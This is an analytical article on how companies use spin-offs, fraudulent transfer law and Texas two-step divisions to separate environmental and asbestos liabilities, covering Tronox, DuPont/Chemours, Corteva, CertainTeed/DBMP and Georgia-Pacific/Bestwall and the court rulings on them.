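The lower figure reflects a bankruptcy rule that gives anyone who has to return a fraudulent transfer a claim against the bankrupt company for the amount returned. Kerr-McGee had agreed to use its claim only to reduce the damages, but the parties disagreed about how much the claim was worth. If Tronox would have paid the claim at 65 cents on the dollar, within the range its commercial creditors expected, a $14.5bn claim would reduce the damages by about $9.4bn, to $5.1bn. If the claim was worth almost nothing, Kerr-McGee would owe nearly the whole amount.

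The parties settled in April 2014 for $5.15bn plus interest, near the bottom of the range, before Gropper set a final figure. A district court approved the deal that November, and it took effect on 21 January 2015 after nobody appealed, according to the EPA's *Settlement Documents*. The Justice Department expected the trust to spend more than $4.4bn on clean-up and environmental claims, and injury claimants shared in the rest.

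### DuPont and Chemours

DuPont made PFAS, a family of chemicals found in non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. PFAS hardly break down in the environment, and researchers have linked them to cancer and other illnesses. In 2015 DuPont spun off its performance chemicals business as a new company, Chemours. According to *The Chemours Company v. DowDupont Inc*, a case note by the law firm Potter Anderson, Chemours paid DuPont a $3.91bn dividend as part of the transaction. It also took on environmental liabilities dating back decades and agreed to indemnify DuPont for them. The indemnity had no cap, and the agreement required all disputes to go to confidential arbitration.

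Chemours sued DuPont in Delaware in 2019, claiming that DuPont's estimates of the liabilities had been "spectacularly wrong" (Michael Leonard, 2019, *Chemours Suit Claims DuPont’s Clean-Up Liability Estimates ‘Spectacularly Wrong’*). It cited a group of injury cases in Ohio and West Virginia, which DuPont had estimated would cost at most $128m and which the two companies settled for $671m in 2017. Chemours asked the court to limit the indemnity to the maximum amounts that DuPont had certified. Failing that, it wanted the dividend back, according to Skadden (2020), the law firm that represented DuPont. DuPont replied that the 2015 agreement was clear and that it had never planned to bankrupt Chemours.

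No court decided whether the estimates were honest. In March 2020 the Delaware Court of Chancery (2020) dismissed the case because even the question of whether the dispute belonged in arbitration was for arbitrators to decide. Chemours had argued that it never really consented to the terms, since DuPont wrote them while controlling both sides. The court rejected this argument, and a commentary on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, explains that a parent need not negotiate with a subsidiary as it would with a stranger. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal that December in a one-page order, according to Randall Chase (2020).

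Kerr-McGee had dictated Tronox's terms in much the same way, but those terms did not protect Kerr-McGee from the litigation trust. The trust was enforcing the rights of creditors, who had not signed the separation agreement. Chemours was solvent and was suing as a party to its own contract, so the court held Chemours to the terms it had signed.

The companies settled in January 2021. Chemours dropped its claims about the spin-off and agreed to pay half of qualifying PFAS costs for up to 20 years. DuPont and Corteva, an agricultural company that came out of DuPont's merger with Dow, agreed to pay the other half. The arrangement covers up to $4bn of costs, so it can save Chemours at most $2bn, about half the dividend it paid. Once the arrangement ends, Chemours's original indemnity applies again.

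Several states have argued that the spin-off was a fraudulent transfer. New Jersey settled in August 2025, when DuPont, Chemours and Corteva agreed to pay $875m over 25 years and set up a reserve in case any of them failed. In August 2026, California added the claim to a lawsuit that is still pending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bonta accuses DuPont of ‘corporate shell game’ to dodge PFAS cleanup* (2026), the state alleges that DuPont knew by 2013 that PFAS would cost it billions and that, to protect its assets and make itself attractive to Dow, it shifted the risk to Chemours without valuable insurance.

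California alleges a motive close to the one Gropper found at Kerr-McGee, but the states have a harder case. Chemours had a substantial business and has stayed out of bankruptcy for eleven years. This is evidence that it was solvent in 2015, although the 2021 deal helped it avoid bankruptcy. The ordinary four-year limit has also long passed, so the states will probably have to argue that it does not bind them or that the spin-off was one step in a longer plan.

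### What the Tronox recovery depended on

The Tronox creditors won almost everything they could have hoped for at trial, but they still waited years for part of the money. The settlement payment arrived twelve years after the oil business moved, nearly nine years after the spin-off and six years after the bankruptcy filing. It was about 36 per cent of the value that Williams said the Tronox companies had lost. In the meantime, Tronox had postponed clean-up work that it could not afford. It is harder to say how much of the eventual clean-up bill the settlement will cover, because some sites need work for decades.

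The creditors were also lucky that the Kerr-McGee companies they sued still owned a valuable oil business. Gropper dismissed Anadarko itself as a defendant before the trial, because it had kept those companies separate and had taken no material assets from them. Anadarko paid the settlement to resolve the claims against the Kerr-McGee companies. If they had failed in an oil-price slump, the trust would have been an unsecured creditor in another bankruptcy. If they had sold the oilfields at a fair price to a buyer who knew nothing of the scheme and had paid the proceeds to shareholders, the buyer would have had a good defence, and the trust would have had to pursue the shareholders. In either case the environmental and injury creditors might have received little beyond the cash in Tronox's plan.

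Kerr-McGee's shareholders had already sold the company to Anadarko for $18bn, so Anadarko's shareholders paid for the settlement and the people who designed the split avoided most of the cost. Future buyers therefore have a reason to investigate a target's recent spin-offs and offer less, which may discourage some sellers.

### Trying to stop a spin-off in advance

In September 2026 California and 20 other states asked a federal court in South Carolina to block a new separation, as Emily Field (2026) reported in *21 States Seek To Halt Corteva's $39B PFAS Liability Spinoff*. Corteva, which now owns the original DuPont company, planned to move $39bn of assets into a new seeds company called Vylor. After the separation went ahead, 15 states and Guam sued in an Indiana state court on 1 October, claiming that the spin-off had put $40bn beyond the reach of PFAS creditors, according to Law360's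 *DuPont, Corteva Accused Of $40B PFAS Asset Shielding*. Vylor and its assets are easy to identify, and the states sued within weeks of the transfer instead of years later. But Corteva has not gone bankrupt, so the states will have to prove that a company still paying its debts has put its creditors at risk.

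## CertainTeed and DBMP: how a Texas two-step is built

Kerr-McGee took more than three years to separate its oil business from its old liabilities. CertainTeed, an American building-products manufacturer owned by the French group Saint-Gobain, made a comparable separation on 23 October 2019. It divided itself under Texas law into two companies, one with nearly all of its business and the other, DBMP, with all of its asbestos liabilities. DBMP filed for bankruptcy exactly three months later.

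### The Texas and Delaware division statutes

Texas legislators created the procedure in 1989 by widening the definition of a merger to include one company becoming two or more, whether or not the original company survives.

The rules are now in the Texas Business Organizations Code. The company's owners approve the plan of merger, and the company files a certificate with the state. Creditors have no vote. When the division takes effect:

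- Each asset belongs to the company that the plan assigns it to, without "any transfer or assignment having occurred".
- Each liability belongs to the company that the plan assigns it to. The other new companies do not owe it unless the plan, a contract or some other law makes them liable.
- All the resulting companies share any liability that the plan leaves out.
- The original company ceases to exist unless the plan keeps it as one of the survivors.

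Because of the no-transfer rule, contracts can usually move without the other party's consent. The company can also use the rule against its creditors, by arguing that fraudulent transfer law does not apply because it never made a transfer. The legislature provided that nothing in the code abridges creditors' rights under existing laws, but it did not spell out how that clause and the no-transfer rule fit together.

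Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, adopted a division procedure for limited liability companies in 2018. Its legislature copied the main idea of the Texas law and settled some questions that Texas had left open.

| | Texas | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Who can divide | Corporations, partnerships and limited liability companies | Limited liability companies, and later limited partnerships |
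| Is an allocation a transfer? | No | Not for the purposes of Delaware law |
| How a creditor finds out who owes its claim | It can ask for a copy of the plan | For six years, a named contact must tell it which company has the claim |
| If a court finds a fraudulent transfer | Creditors keep their existing rights, and the code adds no remedy | All the resulting companies are jointly liable for it |
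| Older contracts | No special rule | A restriction on mergers or asset transfers in a contract signed before August 2018 also covers divisions |

Delaware's joint liability rule matters most to injury claimants. If a court finds that a Delaware division was a fraudulent transfer, the statute makes the operating company liable along with the shell, whatever the plan of division says. In Texas, a claimant has to get the same result under general fraudulent transfer law. A corporation cannot use the Delaware procedure directly, but it can convert to a limited liability company first, so it can largely choose between the two states.

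### Why CertainTeed wanted a bankruptcy court

CertainTeed made asbestos cement pipe, roofing and other products from the 1930s to the early 1990s. *Michael Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (Niemeyer, 2026), an opinion for the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, describes how the lawsuits grew. Claims began in the 1970s, but for decades CertainTeed was a minor defendant and paid less than $10m a year. In the early 2000s the main asbestos manufacturers went bankrupt, which took them out of the lawsuits, so claimants turned to the remaining companies. From 2002 CertainTeed paid claimants an average of $80m a year and its lawyers another $20m to $30m.

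By 2019 CertainTeed had spent about $2bn on more than 300,000 asbestos lawsuits. The average was less than $7,000 a lawsuit, because most asbestos claims end in small settlements or none. CertainTeed had used up its insurance and paid about $1.5bn of the total itself. *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Regarding Order* (Whitley, 2021), the bankruptcy judge's first long decision in the case, put the average cost of defending a case filed since 2012 and tried to verdict at more than $1m. Almost 60,000 claims were pending, though only about 32,200 were on courts' active dockets, and CertainTeed expected new ones for decades.

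These figures support CertainTeed's stated reason for wanting a section 524(g) trust, which could deal with all present and future claims in one place. They also support the claimants' objection that CertainTeed could afford to pay them in full and didn't need a bankruptcy court. It had paid around $100m a year for 17 years and was still a large, functioning business.

### Project Horizon

CertainTeed's lawyers and those of Saint-Gobain's North American holding company had begun planning the restructuring by February 2018, under the codename Project Horizon. According to Whitley, the purpose was to let CertainTeed pursue a 524(g) trust without putting the whole enterprise into chapter 11. By early 2019 they planned to put the asbestos liabilities in a new company with minimal assets, which would then file for bankruptcy. Employees had to sign non-disclosure agreements before they could work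 on the project. Some junior staff worked on a piece called Project Sky without knowing that the restructuring involved asbestos.

The plan had these steps:

1. On 23 October 2019 the original company, which the courts call Old CertainTeed, divided into CertainTeed LLC ("New CertainTeed") and DBMP. Old CertainTeed ceased to exist.
2. New CertainTeed and DBMP signed a funding agreement. New CertainTeed promised to pay DBMP's asbestos liabilities and, if DBMP went bankrupt, the costs of the case and of a 524(g) trust. The promise had no cap.
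3. On 23 January 2020 DBMP filed for chapter 11 in Charlotte, North Carolina, where appeals court precedent makes it hard for claimants to have a case dismissed early.
4. On the same day DBMP asked the court to stop asbestos claimants from suing New CertainTeed, some 80 affiliates and the distributors of CertainTeed's products. The court issued a temporary order within a week and an injunction in August 2021.

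Niemeyer and Whitley between them describe how the two companies started out.

| | New CertainTeed | DBMP |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | All | None |
| Business | Nearly all of the old company's operations | Ownership of Millwork & Panel, a siding and trim maker worth about $150m |
| Cash | Whatever the plan did not give to DBMP | $25m |
| Asbestos claims | None | All |
| Other creditors | All | None |
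| Funding agreement | Must pay | Can demand payment |

DBMP's Millwork & Panel business was projected to earn $16m before tax in 2020, while DBMP's asbestos costs were $100m or more a year. If DBMP had sold the business for its full value of $150m and added its $25m of cash, the money would have covered less than two years of those costs. DBMP was therefore solvent only if the funding agreement was worth roughly the amount promised under it.

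Niemeyer observes that, because of the agreement, the division did not protect any of Old CertainTeed's assets from liability for the asbestos claims. That is correct about the money if New CertainTeed pays. But people with asbestos disease could no longer take a case to a jury and had to wait for a bankruptcy plan, while New CertainTeed kept paying its suppliers and lenders on time. Mesothelioma, the cancer most closely linked to asbestos, usually kills within a year or two of diagnosis. DBMP's one concession on this point was to agree that a claimant with a pending case who was alive when DBMP filed for bankruptcy would not lose any injury damages by dying before the case ended.

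### A claim that belonged to the shell

The claimants wanted to keep suing New CertainTeed, arguing that the division was a fraudulent transfer or that New CertainTeed was Old CertainTeed under another name. Whitley accepted that either theory might succeed, but he stopped the lawsuits because the division had hurt all the asbestos claimants in the same way. A claim for a general injury like that belongs to the bankrupt company's estate, and in the Fourth Circuit the estate has the first chance to bring it.

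The claimants' representatives, not DBMP, brought the case against DBMP's affiliates. The *Notice of Agenda of Matters Scheduled for Hearing on August 6, 2026* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of North Carolina, 2026) names the plaintiffs as the official committee of asbestos claimants and Sander Esserman, the court-appointed representative of people who have not yet fallen ill, "each on behalf of the estate". They are suing New CertainTeed, its parent and Saint-Gobain's North American company.

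Time limits were Kerr-McGee's strongest technical defence, but they don't bar the plaintiffs' claims here, because DBMP filed for bankruptcy three months after the division, well inside the two-year limit. Any company that wants bankruptcy protection soon after a division will have to file before the limit expires.

### Is an allocation a transfer?

The no-transfer rule lets the defendants make an argument that Kerr-McGee could not. Ownership generally depends on state law, even in bankruptcy court. Under Texas law, the factories passed from Old CertainTeed to New CertainTeed without any transfer. DBMP never owned them, so a defendant can argue that DBMP gave nothing away.

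Gleit and Bentley answer that the Texas code does not permit harm to creditors and that fraudulent transfer law overrides it. The creditors' rights clause supports them, because the right to undo a fraudulent transfer already existed in 1989. If the no-transfer rule abolished that right, any insolvent Texas company could defeat its creditors by filing a merger plan, and the clause would protect almost nothing.

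The Bankruptcy Code also has its own definition of a transfer, which covers every direct or indirect way of parting with property, and a federal court can apply it whatever Texas law calls the transaction. Section 548 lets a court undo obligations that a debtor incurred as well as transfers it made. DBMP incurred an obligation, since it began liable for every asbestos claim.

The argument that DBMP never owned the factories is harder to dismiss, because section 548 concerns the debtor's own property. The claimants have to persuade the court to treat DBMP as the continuation of Old CertainTeed for this purpose. They have good reason to ask, because Old CertainTeed ceased to exist at the moment it gave up the factories, and no other company could stand in its place if DBMP cannot.

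Whitley asked both sides for briefs on the Texas statute in 2021 and later wrote that the merger and its allocations "may constitute an avoidable fraudulent transfer". That finding does not settle the point, because it concerned only what the plaintiffs might be able to prove. But he did not treat the no-transfer rule as a complete defence, and given the wording of the two statutes, the rule looks like the weaker of the defendants' main arguments.

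### The dispute over intent

The plaintiffs can also win by proving that CertainTeed meant to hinder or delay its creditors, and Whitley's findings support this claim. He described Project Horizon as a search for a cheaper way to deal with the asbestos claims and found that the restructuring led directly to the bankruptcy. The plaintiffs say that the division, the filing and the injunction were parts of a single plan to isolate asbestos claimants and impair their rights.

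A witness from the CertainTeed side described the project as an attempt to find a "fair and global solution". The defendants can also argue that Congress wrote section 524(g) for companies with overwhelming asbestos claims, so a company that wants to use it is not acting against its creditors. The strength of that defence depends on how the judge views the delay. Every bankruptcy delays creditors, and Congress accepted this when it created the automatic stay. It is less clear that Congress had in mind a company that delays only its injury claimants and keeps paying everyone else.

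The court in the Tronox case relied on documents to decide this question, and the parties here have fought for years over which documents the plaintiffs may see. Lawyers designed and ran Project Horizon, so much of the record is legal advice, which a company can normally keep confidential. It loses that protection if it waives it or used the advice to commit a crime or fraud. In 2025 a court-appointed referee recommended that the company disclose documents about the manoeuvre. DBMP objected that he had misapplied the rules on both exceptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saint-Gobain Unit Fights to Withhold Documents in Asbestos Row* (2025). The bankruptcy court later made its own rulings on confidentiality, and DBMP and its affiliates sought permission to appeal them before the case ended. A district judge refused on 31 August 2026, according to a case summary by the bankruptcy docket tracker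 ElevenFlo (2026). The companies can still appeal at the end of the case.

### Is a promise to pay "value"?

The constructive fraud claim depends on whether the exchange was fair to DBMP, which took on billions of dollars of expected claims and received $25m, a siding business and the funding agreement. The exchange may have been fair if the funding agreement counts as value, but otherwise DBMP received at most $175m.

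The Bankruptcy Code defines value as property, or the payment or securing of a debt, and excludes an "unperformed promise to furnish support" to the debtor or the debtor's relative. State fraudulent transfer acts have a similar exclusion. The Texas act excludes unperformed promises to support the debtor "or another person," unless they were made in the ordinary course of the promisor's business.

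The plaintiffs asked Judge Ashley Austin Edwards, who now has the DBMP case, to rule before trial that the funding agreement falls within the exclusion. She heard the argument on 6 August 2026. Neifeld's *Critical Texas Two-Step Valuation Question in DBMP Fraudulent Transfer Suit Under Advisement* describes it in detail and notes that no court had decided the point before.

Kevin Maclay, for the claimants' committee, told the judge to begin with the statute's exclusion. He argued that if it applies, DBMP received very little, which cannot be reasonably equivalent to the considerable value of Old CertainTeed. The plaintiffs called the agreement an IOU. The defendants described it as a contract and a property right. Felton Parrish, who represents the future claimants, responded by asking what it was a contract to do. He argued that it is a contract to provide support, which the plain words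 of the statute exclude.

Howard Steel, for the defendants, said that the agreement was a valuable, enforceable contract with no cap, available to the estate and its creditors, and that it would be absurd to treat it as worth nothing. He claimed that every court to consider funding obligations had treated them as value, provided they were enforceable and brought an economic benefit. He cited the judge in the Bestwall case, who had found a similar agreement enforceable, and the Fourth Circuit, which had called DBMP's own agreement valuable.

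His colleague Michael Goldstein addressed the word "support", saying that the cases on this exclusion all concerned personal care and that the commentary on the uniform act was about promises like looking after a sick grandmother. On the plaintiffs' reading, almost any commercial promise of funding could be vulnerable. He conceded that no decision expressly limits the word to family support.

Jeffrey Liesemer, also for the committee, answered that none of the defendants' cases had considered this definition of value or involved a fraudulent transfer suit. He was right to discount the Fourth Circuit's remark, because that court was deciding only whether three claimants could escape the stay, and Niemeyer wrote that the legality of the two-step was not before it.

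Read literally, the statute favours the plaintiffs. New CertainTeed promised to pay DBMP's costs, and "support" is a natural word for that. The exclusion covers any debtor, including a company. The ordinary-course exception in the Texas act would not help New CertainTeed, since manufacturers do not routinely promise to pay another company's asbestos claims.

The context favours the defendants. Companies do not have relatives, so Congress was evidently thinking of individuals when it added relatives to the exclusion. The reason for the rule also supports them. If an old man gives his farm to his daughter in return for her promise to look after him, his bank can no longer seize the farm and cannot seize her care instead. A promise to pay the debtor's creditors is different because it benefits them. By August 2026 New CertainTeed had also been funding the bankruptcy for more than six years,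 including the costs of the committee that was suing it. One of the committee's law firms applied for about $1.4m in fees for the first four months of 2026 alone. It is hard to call the promise wholly unperformed, although courts normally measure value at the date of the exchange, and most of the promised money was for claimants, who had yet to receive it.

### The September 2026 ruling

Edwards decided the motion in the DBMP case in September 2026. She held that a funding agreement can count as value, as the title of the American Bankruptcy Institute's report on the ruling indicates (*Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value*). The plaintiffs therefore lost their argument that the promise was worth nothing as a matter of law, but she called for a trial on whether the restructuring was a fraudulent transfer. On the same day, other claimants asked the Supreme Court to review the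 Fourth Circuit's decision about the stay, a petition reported in *Asbestos Claimants Ask Justices To Take On 'Texas Two-Step'* (Wittenberg, 2026).

The harder question for the trial is how much the agreement was worth in October 2019, and what to compare it with. Suppose, using invented figures, that DBMP expected to pay $2bn to claimants and that Old CertainTeed's business was worth $5bn. If New CertainTeed was almost certain to pay, the promise was worth nearly $2bn, and with its $175m of other assets DBMP could cover its debts. The defendants would say that this is a fair exchange, since DBMP's creditors can expect the same payment as before. The plaintiffs would say that Old CertainTeed's creditors previously had claims against a $5bn business, and that DBMP received a promise worth less than half of that.

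The choice of comparison may matter less than it seems, because a constructive fraud claim must also meet one of the three financial tests. The exclusion for promises of support limits what counts as value, but it does not clearly limit what counts as property when a court assesses solvency. The plaintiffs had asked for only partial judgment, so even if they had won their motion, they would have needed further rulings, and the defendants could still have argued that the funding agreement made DBMP solvent.

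### Who would enforce the agreement

The value of the promise also depends on whether DBMP would enforce it, and both DBMP and New CertainTeed belong to Saint-Gobain. If New CertainTeed refused a payment, DBMP's managers would have to decide whether to sue a sister company. If the two companies wanted to amend the agreement, Saint-Gobain would be on both sides of the negotiation. Johnson & Johnson's talc shell replaced its first funding agreement with a narrower one before filing for bankruptcy a second time.

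Chapter 11 reduces this risk while it lasts. DBMP cannot give up a major asset without the court's permission, and a committee can ask the court to let it sue if DBMP will not. New CertainTeed also has strong reasons to pay, because a default would endanger the injunction that protects it and its best defence to the fraudulent transfer suit. But those reasons come from the bankruptcy. If the court dismissed the case, a claimant would have to win a judgment against DBMP and then, if DBMP did not pay, start another proceeding to reach DBMP's rights under the agreement. New CertainTeed could meanwhile pay dividends to its parent, as in the Calder example.

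A buyer of the promise would therefore pay less than its face value, and less still if the buyer could not choose DBMP's managers. The independence of those managers is open to question. The committee and Esserman have brought a related suit against five Saint-Gobain companies and 20 individuals. The defendants include four of the five people whose written testimony DBMP submitted in 2021 to support its request for the injunction.

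## Georgia-Pacific and Bestwall: the courts that let the bankruptcies continue

CertainTeed followed a method that Georgia-Pacific, a maker of paper and building materials, had tried two years earlier. In 2017 Georgia-Pacific divided itself under Texas law into two companies. One kept its name and most of its business, and the other, Bestwall, took its asbestos liabilities. Bestwall filed for chapter 11 in the Western District of North Carolina on 2 November 2017, three months after the split. Almost nine years later it has no confirmed plan. Claimants have asked judges to dismiss the case, to let them sue Georgia-Pacific, to release individual lawsuits from the stay and to appoint an independent trustee. They have lost every time, mostly without a ruling on whether a healthy company may use bankruptcy this way.

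### An injunction for a solvent company

Bestwall faced about 64,000 asbestos claims when it filed for bankruptcy, according to *The asbestos Texas two-step*, a report by Charlotte's public radio station, WFAE. Some came from construction workers who had torn down walls and ceilings containing Georgia-Pacific products. The report describes 1971 documents in which Georgia-Pacific anticipated that its drywall products would make workers ill and lead to lawsuits.

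Bestwall, like DBMP after it, obtained an injunction that extends the stay to its solvent affiliates, including Georgia-Pacific. Without the injunction, claimants could have kept suing Georgia-Pacific, and the two-step would have achieved little.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for North Carolina and four nearby states, upheld the injunction by two votes to one in June 2023. According to Law360's case summaries, *Bestwall LLC*, the full court refused to reconsider in August 2023, and the claimants asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, with the support of 24 states and the District of Columbia. The states argued that companies should not be able to manufacture a court's jurisdiction by dividing themselves. Bestwall replied that the restructuring had no bearing on whether the bankruptcy court had jurisdiction over the injury claims. The Supreme Court declined to hear the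 case in May 2024.

In exchange for the stay, Chapter 11 normally requires a debtor to disclose its finances, get permission for major sales and secured loans, and generally pay its creditors before its owners receive anything. Georgia-Pacific has the protection without these burdens, because only Bestwall is in bankruptcy. Georgia-Pacific's value has grown by more than $7bn since Bestwall filed, and its parent, Koch Inc., has received billions in dividends, according to court filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *‘Two-Step’ Spat Returns as Claimants, Senators Appeal to Justices* (2026). The growth makes it more likely that Georgia-Pacific can honour its funding agreement with Bestwall, but the dividends reduce the money available to do so.

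### Trane's two shells

Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling manufacturer that was once part of Ingersoll-Rand, used Bestwall as a template in 2020. The old Ingersoll-Rand and Trane companies each divided, leaving their asbestos claims with two shells, Aldrich Pump and Murray Boiler. Both shells filed for bankruptcy in the Western District of North Carolina on 18 June 2020. The asbestos creditors' committees in the DBMP and Aldrich bankruptcies told the Supreme Court in a 2026 brief that Trane employees had called the Bestwall case a "data information jackpot".

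The committees oppose the two-step, but their brief bases its central point on the bankruptcy court's findings. The Aldrich court found that the purpose of the two-step was to "isolate the asbestos claimants" and strand them in bankruptcy. It also described the old Ingersoll-Rand and Trane companies as a profitable business whose assets far exceeded its debts, including the asbestos claims. The bankruptcy continued anyway, and in 2024 a Fourth Circuit panel refused to allow an appeal that might have tested it.

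Elsewhere, findings like these might end a case. In the Fourth Circuit they supply at most half of what claimants have to prove.

### Why a solvent company passes the Fourth Circuit's test

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Delaware, dismissed Johnson & Johnson's talc bankruptcy because the shell was not in financial distress. In the Fourth Circuit, a claimant who wants a judge to dismiss a chapter 11 case for bad faith has to prove both of the following:

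- **Subjective bad faith.** The debtor did not really intend to use chapter 11 for its purpose, which is to reorganise a business or preserve its value.
- **Objective futility.** The filing has no real connection to that purpose, usually because the debtor has no realistic prospect of reorganising.

The test comes from *Carolin Corp. v. Miller*, a 1989 case about a company that had filed to stop a foreclosure. It suits that kind of debtor because almost everyone who files for bankruptcy wants to hold off a creditor, and dismissing cases on motive alone would turn away companies that could still recover.

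But a debtor with a rich affiliate can nearly always show that its case isn't futile. Suppose two shells each owe $1bn to injured people. One has $10m and no backer, and the other has an uncapped funding promise from a company worth $20bn. Claimants could easily show that the first shell has no workable plan. They would probably fail to get the second shell's case dismissed, even with an email proving that its managers filed only to wear them down, because the promise that makes its bankruptcy unnecessary also means it can afford to fund a trust.

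According to the committees' brief, the Third Circuit suggested that this difference might explain why the two-step cases were filed in the Fourth Circuit. All five two-step shells, including Johnson & Johnson's, first filed for bankruptcy in the Western District of North Carolina.

### The August 2025 ruling on jurisdiction

The Bestwall committee next argued that bankruptcy law is only for insolvent companies, so a federal court had no jurisdiction over Bestwall. This argument did not depend on bad faith, and a party can raise a jurisdictional objection at any stage, even eight years into a case.

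On 1 August 2025 a divided Fourth Circuit panel rejected the argument. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum wrote that challenges to a debtor's eligibility "are not jurisdictional, even when those challenges are constitutional", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bestwall Defeats Asbestos Claimants Appeal to End Bankruptcy* (2025). According to *The Fourth Circuit’s 2025 Bankruptcy Decisions*, a review by the law firm Ward and Smith, the panel reasoned that bankruptcy cases arise under federal law, that a federal statute gives the courts power to hear them, and that neither the statute nor Article III of the Constitution requires financial distress. Opponents can still object that a debtor is ineligible, acted in bad faith or has proposed an unlawful plan.

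This is an ordinary view of jurisdiction. If solvency were jurisdictional, a dispute over the value of a company's assets could undo years of court orders. Christopher Hampson, a law professor at the University of Florida, told Bloomberg Law that the dissenting judge, Robert King, had identified something important, but that it might not be a jurisdictional failure. Still, the committee lost without the court answering its real question.

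King thought that a company with access to billions of dollars had no place in chapter 11, and called the case a "manufactured sham bankruptcy". The full court voted eight to six against rehearing the case. Ward and Smith advise opponents to concentrate on the hearing where a judge decides whether to confirm a plan. That advice is sound for a law firm or an insurer but much less useful to someone with mesothelioma, since Bestwall has spent almost nine years in bankruptcy without reaching such a hearing.

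### Herlihy v. DBMP

In April 2024 three claimants against DBMP, the CertainTeed shell, asked the bankruptcy court only to lift the stay so that their two lawsuits could continue in Washington and California. The claimants were Michael Herlihy, his wife and the estate of Peter Bergrud. Herlihy had sharpened saw blades from a CertainTeed pipe plant and learned in 2023 that he had mesothelioma. Bergrud, an Air Force veteran who had cut the company's pipe on building sites, died of the disease in 2019.

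Judges in the Fourth Circuit usually decide such requests by weighing the harm to the debtor's estate against the hardship to the person who wants to sue. The bankruptcy judge thought the harm to the estate would be much greater. He reasoned that if these claimants could leave the bankruptcy, so could everyone else, and he had warned in 2021 that lifting the stay would put more than 70,000 cases back into the courts. He also considered it speculative that bankruptcy would be slower, since state courts would face a flood of cases too.

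The claimants did not contest that balance on appeal. They argued that DBMP had filed in bad faith, because it and New CertainTeed could pay every claim in full. In February 2026 Niemeyer, writing for a two-judge majority, accepted that bad faith can justify lifting a stay. But he required the same proof of subjective bad faith and futility that dismissal requires, and found neither.

His main reason was that DBMP wanted a section 524(g) trust, the kind Congress had created for companies with large asbestos liabilities. Section 524(g) does not require insolvency, whereas the Bankruptcy Code expressly requires it of a city that files for bankruptcy. A 1994 congressional report had also recognised another kind of distress, the "lingering uncertainty" about future claims that makes it harder for a company to raise money. On futility, the bankruptcy court had found a reasonable possibility that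 a plan would succeed.

The point about the statute's wording is strong. The point about raising money fits a two-step less well, because the company that needed investors was Old CertainTeed, whose operating business never entered bankruptcy, and DBMP has little use for new capital. Niemeyer also went further than the bankruptcy judge in writing that the claimants had presented no evidence of bad faith. The judge had said he was not comfortable reaching that conclusion on the existing record. The same court had earlier found that the restructuring was a search for a cheaper way to handle asbestos claims, which is at least some evidence of motive. Niemeyer would presumably answer that a company may save money by using a procedure Congress offers.

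The majority listed several questions that it was not deciding:

- whether a court should dismiss DBMP's bankruptcy, since nobody had filed a motion to dismiss it;
- whether the Texas two-step is appropriate or legal;
- whether the Constitution allowed Congress to offer section 524(g) to companies that had not shown they were insolvent.

King dissented again, writing that the Fourth Circuit had become a "safe haven" for very wealthy companies trying to evade asbestos lawsuits. On almost every issue, the Bankruptcy Code puts the burden of proof on the party that opposes lifting the stay, so King thought DBMP had to show good faith, whereas the majority made the claimants show bad faith. He also objected that the majority had treated a request by a few people as an attack on the whole bankruptcy. That objection is harder to accept, because a ruling that DBMP had filed in bad faith would have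 helped every other claimant who wanted to leave the bankruptcy.

The decision affected creditors well beyond the three claimants, because creditors have few other ways out of a stay. A month later, a federal district judge upheld a similar refusal to lift the stay in the Bestwall case, according to Mealey's *Judge Upholds Denial Of Stay Relief In Georgia-Pacific Debtor's Bankruptcy Case* (2026).

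### The Supreme Court and Congress

In February 2026, the Bestwall committee asked the Supreme Court to review the jurisdiction ruling. A group of bankruptcy professors supported the request and compared the case to *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1999), in which the Court had overturned a class settlement that bound asbestos claimants. The parties to that settlement had not shown that there was too little money to pay everyone. The professors argued that a solvent company should not be able to use bankruptcy to impose limits that it couldn't impose through a class action.

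Senators Dick Durbin and Sheldon Whitehouse, both Democrats, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, also filed a brief, which said the Fourth Circuit had given companies a "well-defined playbook" for fending off injury claims. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 1 June 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy* (2026) reported. A refusal sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with the Fourth Circuit. They may have passed over the case because the ruling below concerned only jurisdiction, which made it poorly suited to deciding what counts as bad faith.

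According to ABI, the *Herlihy* claimants' petition, filed in September, asks whether pursuing bankruptcy as part of a two-step shows a lack of good faith and so gives a judge cause to lift the stay. The petition was still pending on 23 October 2026, when 20 states and the District of Columbia urged the Court to take it. Sullivan (2026), in *State AGs Take Aim At 'Texas Two-Step' In Brief To Justices*, reports that they argued the Fourth Circuit's ruling threatens the states' power to enforce their own laws. A win for the claimants might settle only when a judge must lift a stay, and leave open whether the division was lawful.

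Congress could settle that question by statute, but bills to do so have failed to pass. The Nondebtor Release Prohibition Act, introduced in 2021, would have required courts to dismiss a chapter 11 case filed by a company that a recent division had loaded with liabilities. The Ending Corporate Bankruptcy Abuse Act, which Whitehouse and Hawley sponsored in 2024, would have made it easier to dismiss two-step filings for bad faith. In March 2026 members of Congress introduced another bill, aimed at bankruptcy forum shopping, according to Law360's *Official Committee of Asbestos Claimants of Bestwall LLC, Petitioner v. Bestwall LLC*. Limits on forum shopping could affect two-steps because the shells have become North Carolina companies shortly before filing there. The limits would not stop a company from dividing, but they could send its shell to a court whose test makes dismissal easier.

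### Equal treatment or delay

Defenders of the two-step say that one court can handle asbestos claims more fairly than hundreds. The US Chamber of Commerce and a tort reform group made this argument in support of Georgia-Pacific in 2023, calling bankruptcy a legitimate and efficient way to manage its lawsuits. Under a trust, two people with the same disease and similar exposure should receive similar payments, whereas juries might award one of them millions and the other nothing, depending on the state, the lawyer and chance. A trust also keeps money for people who will not fall ill for another twenty years, when Georgia-Pacific may be financially weaker.

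The argument about future claimants is most persuasive when there isn't enough money. If Georgia-Pacific can pay everybody, as the companies imply by emphasizing the uncapped funding agreement, early claimants take nothing from later ones. The remaining concern is that the business could decline over several decades. A court could address that by requiring security or restricting dividends, without stopping current lawsuits.

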